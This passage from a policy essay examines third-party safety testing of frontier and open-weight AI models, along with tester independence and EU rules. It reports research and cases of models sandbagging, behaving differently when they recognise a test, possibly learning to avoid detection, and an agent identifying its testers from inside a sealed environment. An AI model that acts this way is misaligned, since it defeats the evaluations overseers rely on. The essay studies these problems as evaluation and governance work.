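Under a hypothetical legal limit of 48 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass by the usual method and fail by the other two. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The Decoder also noted that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, so there are few tasks for measuring performance at the top of the range.

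METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. METR based this on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but another evaluator could not derive it from the time horizon alone. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

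The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes simulated scenarios that test whether a model is inclined to sabotage safety research when it has opportunities to do so as a research assistant inside an AI company. The institute tested no other way that people could lose control of AI. A good result for an open-weight model would also apply only to the version tested.

A low score on a loss-of-control test is harder to interpret than a low score in the other fields. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A legal pass mark cannot work if the best and worst models both get low scores. Loss-of-control tests can inform a regulator's judgement, but they are the furthest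 from supporting a fixed limit.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it would in ordinary use. It might also underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In both cases the results make the model look safer than it is, even if the developer has done nothing dishonest.

Researchers have found signs inside models that they recognize when they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier used the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. At the best point in each model, it scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that across 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters, this internal signal grows steadily with model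 size. If this continues, tests will become less trustworthy as models become more capable.

A detectable internal difference does not prove that the model acts on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) treats recognising a test and changing behaviour because of it as separate questions, and studies them in open models from seven families. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that it also matters what the model thinks is being tested. In its written reasoning, a model may guess that the test is of its skill at following instructions or of whether it obeys safety guidelines. The paper links the first guess with complying with the request. A cap on the share of runs in which a model mentions being tested would therefore be a poor standard, because that share can fall while the mentions relevant to safety stay as frequent as before.

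Evaluators have had mixed success so far in making tests look more like ordinary use. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, models did little better than chance at telling real coding work from routine tasks run in the institute's test environment. When asked, they could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work, probably because of the scenarios' content. In another AISI experiment, an agent in a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity.

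*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a test was realistic enough. Developers would simulate ordinary use, state the rate of misbehaviour they expect, and compare it with what happens after release. This would suit a law well, because a developer whose forecasts were repeatedly wrong would lose credibility. It works less well for open-weight models, because their developers see little of how the models are used, although companies that host them could supply some of that information.

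Any evaluator with a model's weights can examine its internal activity, whereas the tester of a closed model needs the company's permission. Evaluators can also fine-tune an open-weight model to perform as well as it can on dangerous tasks, which makes sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) less likely but doesn't rule it out. A legal standard could require testers to report signs that a model recognized it was being tested, and to repeat key tests under more natural conditions. It could not yet specify how much recognition invalidates a result.

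### Few developers test open weights as open weights

These problems affect all models, but open-weight models also need tests that cover what people can do to them after release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, argues that most existing practice was made for closed models and fails to account for the distinct risks of open ones. It calls for "proportional evaluation", meaning testing that takes those risks into account, and sets out four criteria for it (PE1 to PE4). The paper also reviews open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one of 37 model families met all four criteria, and most met none.

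One of the four researchers, Stephen Casper, also led the survey of ten model families that found worst-case fine-tuning tests only in OpenAI's documents, so the two findings are not fully independent. The RAND count is larger and more recent, though, and shows a similar pattern. Lawmakers often require everyone to do what careful companies already do, but for open-weight models they would have very little practice to copy. If a law required only what most developers do now, it would leave out the most relevant tests. Requiring all four criteria would mean something new for 36 of the 37 families.

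Counting families also treats weak and powerful models the same. Some of the 36 families may pose so little danger that a full set of tests would be excessive, and a law would have to specify which ones.

### What testers have agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. China, where most of the capable open-weight models now come from, is not a member. The network's points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed in February 2026, mostly concern good method:

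- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, and say so in their report.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are.
- They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in expected use, and adjust the test accordingly.
- Even when money is short, they should check for faults, for example by reading records of what the model did.
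- They should also consider different languages, since safeguards may work better in some than in others.

The members did not agree on any pass marks. They left open whether an evaluation should begin with a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. They also did not settle what to prioritise on a limited budget, how uniform reports should be, or how much detail to publish when the detail could help someone misuse a model. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue this work.

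The Frontier Model Forum likewise reports that no technical standards exist for testing the capabilities of the most advanced models, so evaluators design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. The Forum's members would face the tests, so they have a reason to stress how immature the field is, but the government institutes' list of open questions supports the same conclusion. The Forum adds that a test that relies on company secrets may be impossible to replicate exactly, and that a model can answer the same question differently each time. Published weights make replication easier, and repeated runs can average out much of the variation.

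Formal guidance has started with the simpler methods. NIST's AI 800-2 covers automated question sets, as *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) notes. Even these need detailed rules because, in the same paper, measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. If a law required a score of 80%, a model that scored 85% in one format could fail with 65% in another.

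The existing agreement is enough to support a duty to test and report. A legislature could require an outside evaluator to look for named dangers, state how hard it tried to draw them out, report the uncertainty in its results and disclose any cheating. But there is no agreed score yet that the law could use to separate safe models from dangerous ones. Laws often set provisional limits and correct them later, which is reasonable for closed models, but a correction would come too late for open-weight models already released under a lenient limit.

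### Testing in two stages

Even with good standards, someone would have to decide which models need the most thorough tests. Anthropic's 2024 proposal and UK AISI's practice both begin with a quick automated screen and examine only the worrying models in depth. AISI reported in 2024 that the light tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting, while the most intensive tests could take several weeks. It warned that the light tests had low accuracy and might not reveal a model's best abilities. It said that how far they could replace deeper tests was an open scientific question.

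Suppose that 100 models are due for release and two of them are dangerous. A screening test costs $20,000 per model and catches 95% of dangerous models, but wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. Flagged models then go through a full test, which costs $1 million per model and, for simplicity, is always accurate.

dangerous models flagged = 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

safe models flagged = 98 × 0.20 = 19.6

About 21.5 models therefore go on to full testing, and 0.1 dangerous models get through on average. The screens cost $2 million and the full tests $21.5 million, for a total of $23.5 million, compared with $100 million for fully testing every model. About ten in every eleven full tests go to safe models, so a flag is a reason to look closer but only weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

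The results change if the screen is worse:

| Screen | Full tests | Dangerous models missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 20% | 21.5 | 0.1 | $23.5 million |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 50% | 50.9 | 0.1 | $52.9 million |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 20% | 20.8 | 0.8 | $22.8 million |
| No screen, full test for all | 100 | 0 | $100 million |

A screen that raises too many false alarms more than doubles the cost of testing, and developers would soon complain. It is harder to notice when a screen misses dangerous models. If it catches only 60% of them, it lets through eight times as many as before and testing costs $700,000 less, so a regulator who looked only at spending would think the system had improved.

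The averages also assume that the screen's mistakes are independent, but a single weakness could make it miss both dangerous models. Refusals could cause this. The released gpt-oss, for example, scored zero on one of OpenAI's biology tests because it refused to answer. A screen that leaves refusals in place could pass every dangerous model that refuses. For open-weight models, even the screen should therefore test a version that no longer refuses.

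A regulator could check the screen by fully testing some of the models it passed, but this would be slow and expensive. With the 60% screen, only about one in 100 passed models would be dangerous, so finding one miss would take roughly 100 full tests, or $100 million. It would be cheaper to plant models with a known hidden ability among the others and count how many of them the screen catches. UK AISI used a similar exercise, which it calls an auditing game, to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging. A law that relied on screening could require such a trial before a passing result exempts a developer from the full test.

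## Who could do the testing, and how independent would they be?

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Evaluators work without uniform rules and have much less power than the companies they assess, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that nobody has settled who would pay them or how much they would get to see.

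### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Usual source of money | Classified knowledge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxes | Yes | Low pay, political control |
| Non-profit evaluator | Donations, sometimes developers | Only if a government shares it | Small staff |
| Commercial firm | Clients, often developers | Only if a government shares it | Needs repeat business |
| University group | Research grants | Rarely | Little computing power, slow publication |

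Classified knowledge matters most in testing for weapons risks. A tester must know which steps most attackers fail at before it can judge whether a model helps with them, and governments can't share that information with every laboratory that wants to test models. UK AISI has close ties to the agencies that hold such information. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and the interim director it appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

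Non-profits such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have specialised in how models behave with little human direction, but they are small. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that under an agreement of November 2026, Apollo is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. That is two person-years of work. Giving the same attention to each of the 37 open-weight model families in RAND's review would take 74 person-years, though most would need far less.

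Commercial firms can probably expand fastest, because fees pay for new staff. Universities have experts in nearly every relevant field and don't rely on testing contracts for income, but they have depended on developers for access to closed models. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that companies generally choose which researchers join their access programmes, which invites favouritism.

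Few organisations have all the necessary skills, so Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that testers subcontract or form consortia. A government institute could then run the tests that need classified information, while a non-profit or a firm does the rest.

### The American and British institutes

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer put UK AISI's funding in July 2026 at almost six times that amount, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. By November the gap was about eightfold, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Even METR, a non-profit, announced $71 million in new funding commitments within six months, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges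 Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

A bill in Congress would give the American centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. Recruitment is also a problem because people who can test these models can easily earn more in the private sector.

The centre still had no permanent director in November 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman also runs NIST, the centre's parent institute.

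In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Partners still release some of its work, as Scale AI did with the DualChem questions. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the government could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

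UK AISI isn't detached from politics either. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Like CAISSI, it has no regulatory powers. But it still publishes work, including guidance for other third-party evaluators on how to draw out a model's abilities and make results comparable. Developers also use its findings. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISSI found.

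These institutes don't depend on developers for money, but a government can underfund its own institute or keep the results secret. A law that relied on a government tester would have to protect the tester's budget and its right to publish a verdict, even if the tester withheld details that could help an attacker.

### When the developer chooses and pays

Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from four developers who pay equal fees. It could lose a quarter of its income by writing a harsh report on one model, or more if the report scares off the other clients. It loses nothing by writing a lenient report unless something goes wrong, and even then it may be hard to connect the damage to a poor test.

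Fees are only one way for testers to become dependent. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some skilled testers may come from AI companies and still hold shares they cannot yet sell. Others may hope for a job at a company they assess. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives systematically biased findings in management's favour. Their best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

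A tester that turns down fees can still face doubts about its independence. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models for testing. In September 2026 a Substack writer, Kevin Bass, alleged that money from a donor's stake in Anthropic indirectly supports METR. Protos reported the allegation without verifying it, and the head of one of the funders named said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. A donor's stake in a developer is a weaker tie between tester and developer than a fee the developer can withdraw, but the tester should still disclose it.

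Developers can also influence what evaluators publish, and the Associated Press notes that they can restrict an evaluator's access or stop using it. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give evaluators much more than the public gets, including unfinished models, source code and conversations with researchers. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

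These terms make it hard for OpenAI to hide a bad result, although readers may not see the evidence behind it. The blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Employees also need to be able to speak to evaluators. CNBC reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would make interviews with staff less useful as evidence.

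Developers and auditors partly disagree about what outside evaluators should do. The Frontier Model Forum describes external evaluators as complementing a developer's own assessment, for example by confirming that its methods measure the relevant risks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria. An evaluator who only checks the developer's methods may miss a danger that those methods were not designed to find.

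### Four remedies

**A regulator could assign the tester.** The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, covers how the Commission appoints independent experts for its own investigations and how developers must give them access to a model. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, also planned to spend €9.08 million on outside contractors to help it assess risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. These testers answer to the regulator, so a developer unhappy with them can't replace them.

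Assigning testers still requires good criteria for judging their independence. The draft regulation looked at experts' ownership, management, staff and contracts over a 12-month period. The Future of Life Institute (2026) considered this too weak. An expert whose large contract with the developer ended just before that period could still qualify.

**Developers could pay into a common fund.** In the example above, the four developers would still contribute $2 million in total, but the evaluator would receive the money whatever it concluded. Koivula and Tlaie cite a German precedent. After a fatal explosion in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and the TÜV inspection bodies grew out of it. An association that insures the boilers it inspects loses money if it is too lenient. A fund that provided no insurance would make evaluators less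 dependent on individual developers, but it wouldn't reward them for being right.

**Accreditation** would keep incompetent or compromised testers out of the market. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with extra endorsements for specialities. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, with the power to withdraw a tester's accreditation. The think tank interface would have the AI Office run an accreditation scheme in Europe. It also proposes requiring third-party assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search finds no qualified assessor. That exemption would need checks, because a developer could put little effort into the search. Even after a genuine search, a small developer might find every evaluator busy with larger clients.

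**Rotation** would force a developer to change testers after a fixed period, so that the two don't grow too close. It works badly while qualified testers are scarce, since each new team has to learn the developer's systems from scratch. It also spreads knowledge of those systems to more people. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) identifies a similar risk whenever one evaluator works for several companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods before people move between industry and audit jobs, and standard contract terms that stop companies from choosing auditors they expect to be lenient.

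Assignment and pooled funding address the conflict of interest most directly, because the developer no longer chooses the tester or pays it directly. Under accreditation and rotation, the developer still does both. But a regulator that picks the tester can be under political pressure, as CAISSI's year suggests, and small developers would need to know how a pooled fund set their contributions.

### How the EU AI Office would score evaluators

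Under the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, developers of the most capable models are expected to involve external evaluators, whom they usually hire themselves. The AI Office therefore wants a way to judge whether the evaluator was good enough. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office asked developers about independent external evaluations, among other things, in its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026.

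The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a system that would score evaluators on their qualifications and their independence. Qualified evaluators should know the relevant field, such as biology or hacking, and have the skills to evaluate systemic risks. They should also be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence to count as independent. The Commission's AI Office presented the proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on 21 October.

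Experts from 19 organisations attended the workshop. In its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission had asked for people with experience of high-quality evaluations or a record of leading work on AI governance, so some participants may later seek a good score themselves. The response was positive overall, but participants asked for clarification of the scoring system and suggested changes to how it would measure financial and managerial independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in its report, which it presents as its current view and may revise as the field develops. The proposal doesn't cover the experts the Commission appoints for its own evaluations.

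Financial independence understandably attracted comments. A fee is easy to count, but the scorer also has to decide how to treat free use of a model, a donor's shares or a former employee's unsold equity. Combining the scores is also difficult. If a regulator averaged them, an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for expertise and 3 for independence would tie with one that scored 6 on both. Requiring a minimum score on each would exclude experts who aren't independent enough, but it would also leave fewer evaluators to choose from.

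### How much the tester gets to see

An independent tester can still miss a danger if it sees too little. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for testing a model:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
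| AL3, white-box | Examine everything inside the model and fine-tune it | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

A test that decides whether to publish a model's weights belongs in the last row. Testers of closed models have often had much less access than that, and too little time. Apollo and UK AISI had under a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some evaluators get no access before release. A period of 20 working days or more lets testers design tests for the particular model and repeat those that fail, but it takes up the developer's staff time and can delay the launch.

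Regulators also depend on developers' cooperation. In May 2026, UK AISI was the only European authority that had tested Anthropic's Mythos directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The European Commission had held four or five meetings with the company without getting access to the model. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August.

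Brundage and colleagues look beyond the model to the whole company. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AAL) describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly draws conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends this as the baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and less reason to take the company's word, and it covers risks across the organisation. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.
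- **AAL-3** requires the auditor to take still less for granted. Neither the technology nor the organisations are ready for it yet.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company, and is also out of reach for now.

The levels would stop a company from presenting a light check as a thorough one. Staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and the product-testing company UL Solutions are among the paper's many authors, and some of these organizations would gain work if auditing became common. Not every author endorses every claim.

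The paper leaves most questions about open weights aside. It deals with companies that hold secrets and keep control of their systems, so an audit covers matters such as protection against model theft, internal use of AI and continuous monitoring of the company's service. Theft protection and monitoring lose most of their purpose once the weights are public. But the paper counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, which would include the leading open-weight models. An AAL-2 audit of a company that develops one could establish how it decided to publish the weights, but not how others have since altered the model.

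### What open weights change

Once a model's weights are published, any tester can have the model access of AL3 without the developer's permission. The developer cannot choose the testers, set a deadline or watch the test. The EU's draft rules for the Commission's evaluations included a provision to make developers switch off their logging, which is unnecessary when testers run a downloaded model on their own machines.

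Universities and small non-profits gain most from open weights because they have the least power to negotiate access. A developer also can't cut off these testers' access to the model after an unfavorable report. This removes one pressure on their independence, but not the pressure from fees.

Downloading the weights doesn't give testers the information that belongs to AL3. They still lack internal test results, records of how the company decided to release the model, and the training data, unless the developer publishes that data. If a developer claims to have filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, an outsider can test how much biology the model knows and how quickly fine-tuning restores it, but can't check what the filter removed. If the model does badly on biology tests, the outsider can't easily tell whether the filter worked or the model is weak in biology for other reasons.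 The developer would have to provide its records or a comparison model trained without the filter.

Before release, testers need either the weights or a protected way to work on them. A leak at this stage would in effect publish the model before anyone knew whether it was safe. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let evaluators use many white-box tools without holding the weights. Secure enclaves, which run computations in a sealed part of a computer, could also be used, but they still need all parties online at the same time. Legal and physical measures include confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and rooms where evaluators can read documents on site.

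These measures require staff that a small developer may not have. But a developer that plans to publish the weights has fewer trade secrets to protect, so it could simply give a copy to a trusted evaluator. The evaluator would then need security good enough for a model that may turn out to be dangerous. It would also need secure test environments, because test runs reached real outside systems in 2026.

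### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Outsiders who test a closed model without an agreement may break the company's terms of service. Klyman and colleagues examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected third-party research. Some companies protected people who looked for ordinary security flaws, such as those that allow unauthorised access to accounts, but not people who tested whether a model would help build a cyberweapon. Meta reserved the right to decide for itself whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic offered some wider protection or rewards.

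Researchers who ignore such terms risk losing their accounts or being sued. Klyman and colleagues point to two American laws that companies could use against them: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans hacking, and a section of copyright law that bans breaking digital locks. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company argued that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

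Klyman and colleagues propose two "safe harbours", which protect people who follow agreed rules. The legal one would stop companies from suing over good-faith research if the researchers report flaws responsibly and otherwise obey the law. The technical one would stop companies from suspending or slowing the accounts of vetted researchers. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted similar protection, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). The main difficulty is telling researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers. Klyman and colleagues suggest impartial review of applications, and Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice.

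Open weights make much of this unnecessary. A tester with its own copy of the model has no account that can be suspended and doesn't enter anyone else's computer, so the hacking law should rarely apply. The licence may still restrict what the tester does. A safe harbour limited to otherwise lawful research also would not cover someone who broke weapons or export laws while eliciting a model's most dangerous abilities. The most realistic biological tests therefore still need a government's permission or involvement, even when the model is free to download.

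## Which laws already require outside testing, and how do they treat open weights?

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests of AI models, through a code of practice that most leading developers have signed. The American states that regulate these developers mostly make them publish information, although Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. The federal government relies on companies to volunteer for testing.

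Auditing a company is different from testing its models. An auditor might check whether a company followed its own safety rules without ever running a model, so the company could pass its yearly audit and publish the weights of an untested model a month later. A tester might find that a model can help someone make a virus, but learn nothing about how its developer makes decisions.

| Regime | Who is covered | Outside check | Small developers of open-weight models |
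|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | None required: insiders or outsiders may evaluate the model | Covered if the model poses systemic risk |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with a systemic-risk model | Test of the model before release, with two exceptions | Covered, but may ask the AI Office for help |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | Annual audit of the company | Outside, unless they could spend that much |
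| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | None, but large developers disclose their use of outsiders | Basic disclosures and incident reports above the compute line |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, on lines similar to California's | None | Outside the main duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above $500 million in revenue | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside the audit duty |
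| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers who volunteer | Federal review | Open-weight models reportedly exempt |

### Which models the EU tests

The AI Act's rules have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Models released earlier have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission lists the basic duties as writing technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. Only developers of systemic-risk models must also test for dangers.

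Under Article 51, a model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once a model's training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, though Technology's Legal Edge notes that a developer can contest the presumption with evidence of what the model can do. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 falls below this threshold despite its high score, so it would enter the class only if the Commission designated it.

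Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, exempts some open models from the documentation duties. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The developer does not have to publish the training data, so many open-weight models could qualify. A model whose licence bans certain uses, as Meta's banned military ones, might not.

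The EU AI Act's open-source exemption frees developers only from providing documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which is also when the Act starts to require testing, so publishing the weights never excuses a developer from testing.

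Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not require outside evaluators, and a recital to the Act accepts either internal or independent external testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, nevertheless described the use of external experts as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Whether the Act requires outside testing makes little difference to most leading developers, because they accepted such a duty by signing the code.

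### When the code requires an outsider

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how developers can meet Article 55. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, and developers can comply in another way. According to the European Commission, those who do not sign report to the AI Office on how they intend to comply. A signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer who withdrew to avoid outside testing would still have to persuade the AI Office that its own tests were good enough.

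Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the EU market. They must repeat it if their reasons for considering the model safe no longer hold, or if people start using the model in a materially different way. Between these assessments, they can run automated tests that need not meet the same standard.

Appendix 3.5 brings in the outsiders. As part of the full assessment, qualified independent evaluators must test the model alongside the developer's own team. They do this for each systemic risk separately. Four risks are always on the list:

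- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The first three overlap heavily with Anthropic's proposed framework. The code treats the fourth danger in that framework, the ability to automate AI research, as a possible source of risk.

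Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they receive, and be independent of the developer by a standard much like the one in the AI Office's proposed scoring system.

Developers have to give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Depending on the test, this can include access to the model's internal activity, relevant training data and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

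Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and whether the outside tests influenced its decision. The developer includes any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. Samwald and colleagues also require at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which gives the office some way to check the scores.

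The evaluators have no veto. Each developer sets its own measurable risk levels, adds a safety margin and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must reduce the risk before proceeding. This avoids the need for an official pass mark, which testers have not yet agreed on, but it means each developer judges its own model against a standard it wrote, although the AI Office can dispute the result.

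### How the code handles open weights

The code has no separate test for open-weight models, but several of its general rules are relevant to them. Elicitation must match what likely attackers could do, and the code lists fine-tuning among the methods. How well safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks depends on how the developer plans to distribute the model. The safety margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment.

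These rules, applied strictly, would require tests like OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss. But the code does not specify a budget for the simulated attacker or an amount of fine-tuning, so two signatories could test the same open-weight model very differently and both claim to have followed the code. RAND's review found little established practice against which to judge such claims.

The code's remedies suit open weights less well. For unacceptable risks, it lists withholding, restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model, but only withholding is sure to work for open weights. The code also mentions staged access as a possible safeguard, including an initial period in which the developer does not publish the weights.

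Security duties, which guard against theft, end when the weights become public. They never apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download, since stealing it would give a thief little. A small developer whose model trails the best open-weight ones could therefore save a good deal on security, but the exemption does not remove the duty to test.

### The two exceptions

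A developer can release a model without outside testing if it looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. It must start the search early and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must treat the missing outside test as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

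This prevents a start-up's launch from being blocked when every good evaluator is busy. The code does not specify how much extra caution the developer must show in return. If no evaluators apply for a month, that is a weak reason to publish the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

The second exception covers "similarly safe or safer" models. A developer compares the new model with an older reference model and skips the outside test if the new one adds no material risk. The reference must meet three conditions:

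- It came onto the market before the publication of the code in July 2025, or it has passed a full assessment and the AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about it. The code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for other models if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

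The new model must then score no higher than the reference model on any relevant light-weight benchmark, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. It must not create a materially different way of causing harm, or differ in design, abilities or safeguards in a way that could foreseeably make it more dangerous. The developer must allow for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

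Suppose a company has a closed model that passed a full assessment and now wants to publish the weights of a smaller model with equal or lower benchmark scores. The smaller model meets the benchmark condition, but the closed model may have been safe partly because of its filters and account checks, which the smaller model will lack once published. The code lists release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards as sources of systemic risk. On a fair reading, the company could not use the exception unless the closed model had been safe without those controls.

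Using a rival's open-weight model as the reference would also be difficult. Anyone can download the weights, but a full assessment may require training data and internal test results that the rival never published. The exception will therefore be easier to use for large developers with many assessed models than for a start-up releasing its first model.

The comparison applies to one risk at a time. A model that has improved at hacking but not at biology might need outside testers only for cyberattacks. This could reduce the cost considerably while still testing the risk that has changed. It is less clear whether a model that skipped outside testing can serve as the reference for the next model. If it can, small gains could add up unexamined, as they do under a rising marginal-risk baseline.

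A reference model can also lose its status, for example if someone discovers a danger in it. A developer that relied on it then has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped. For an open-weight model, the skipped tests would take place after publication.

### Outside testing after release

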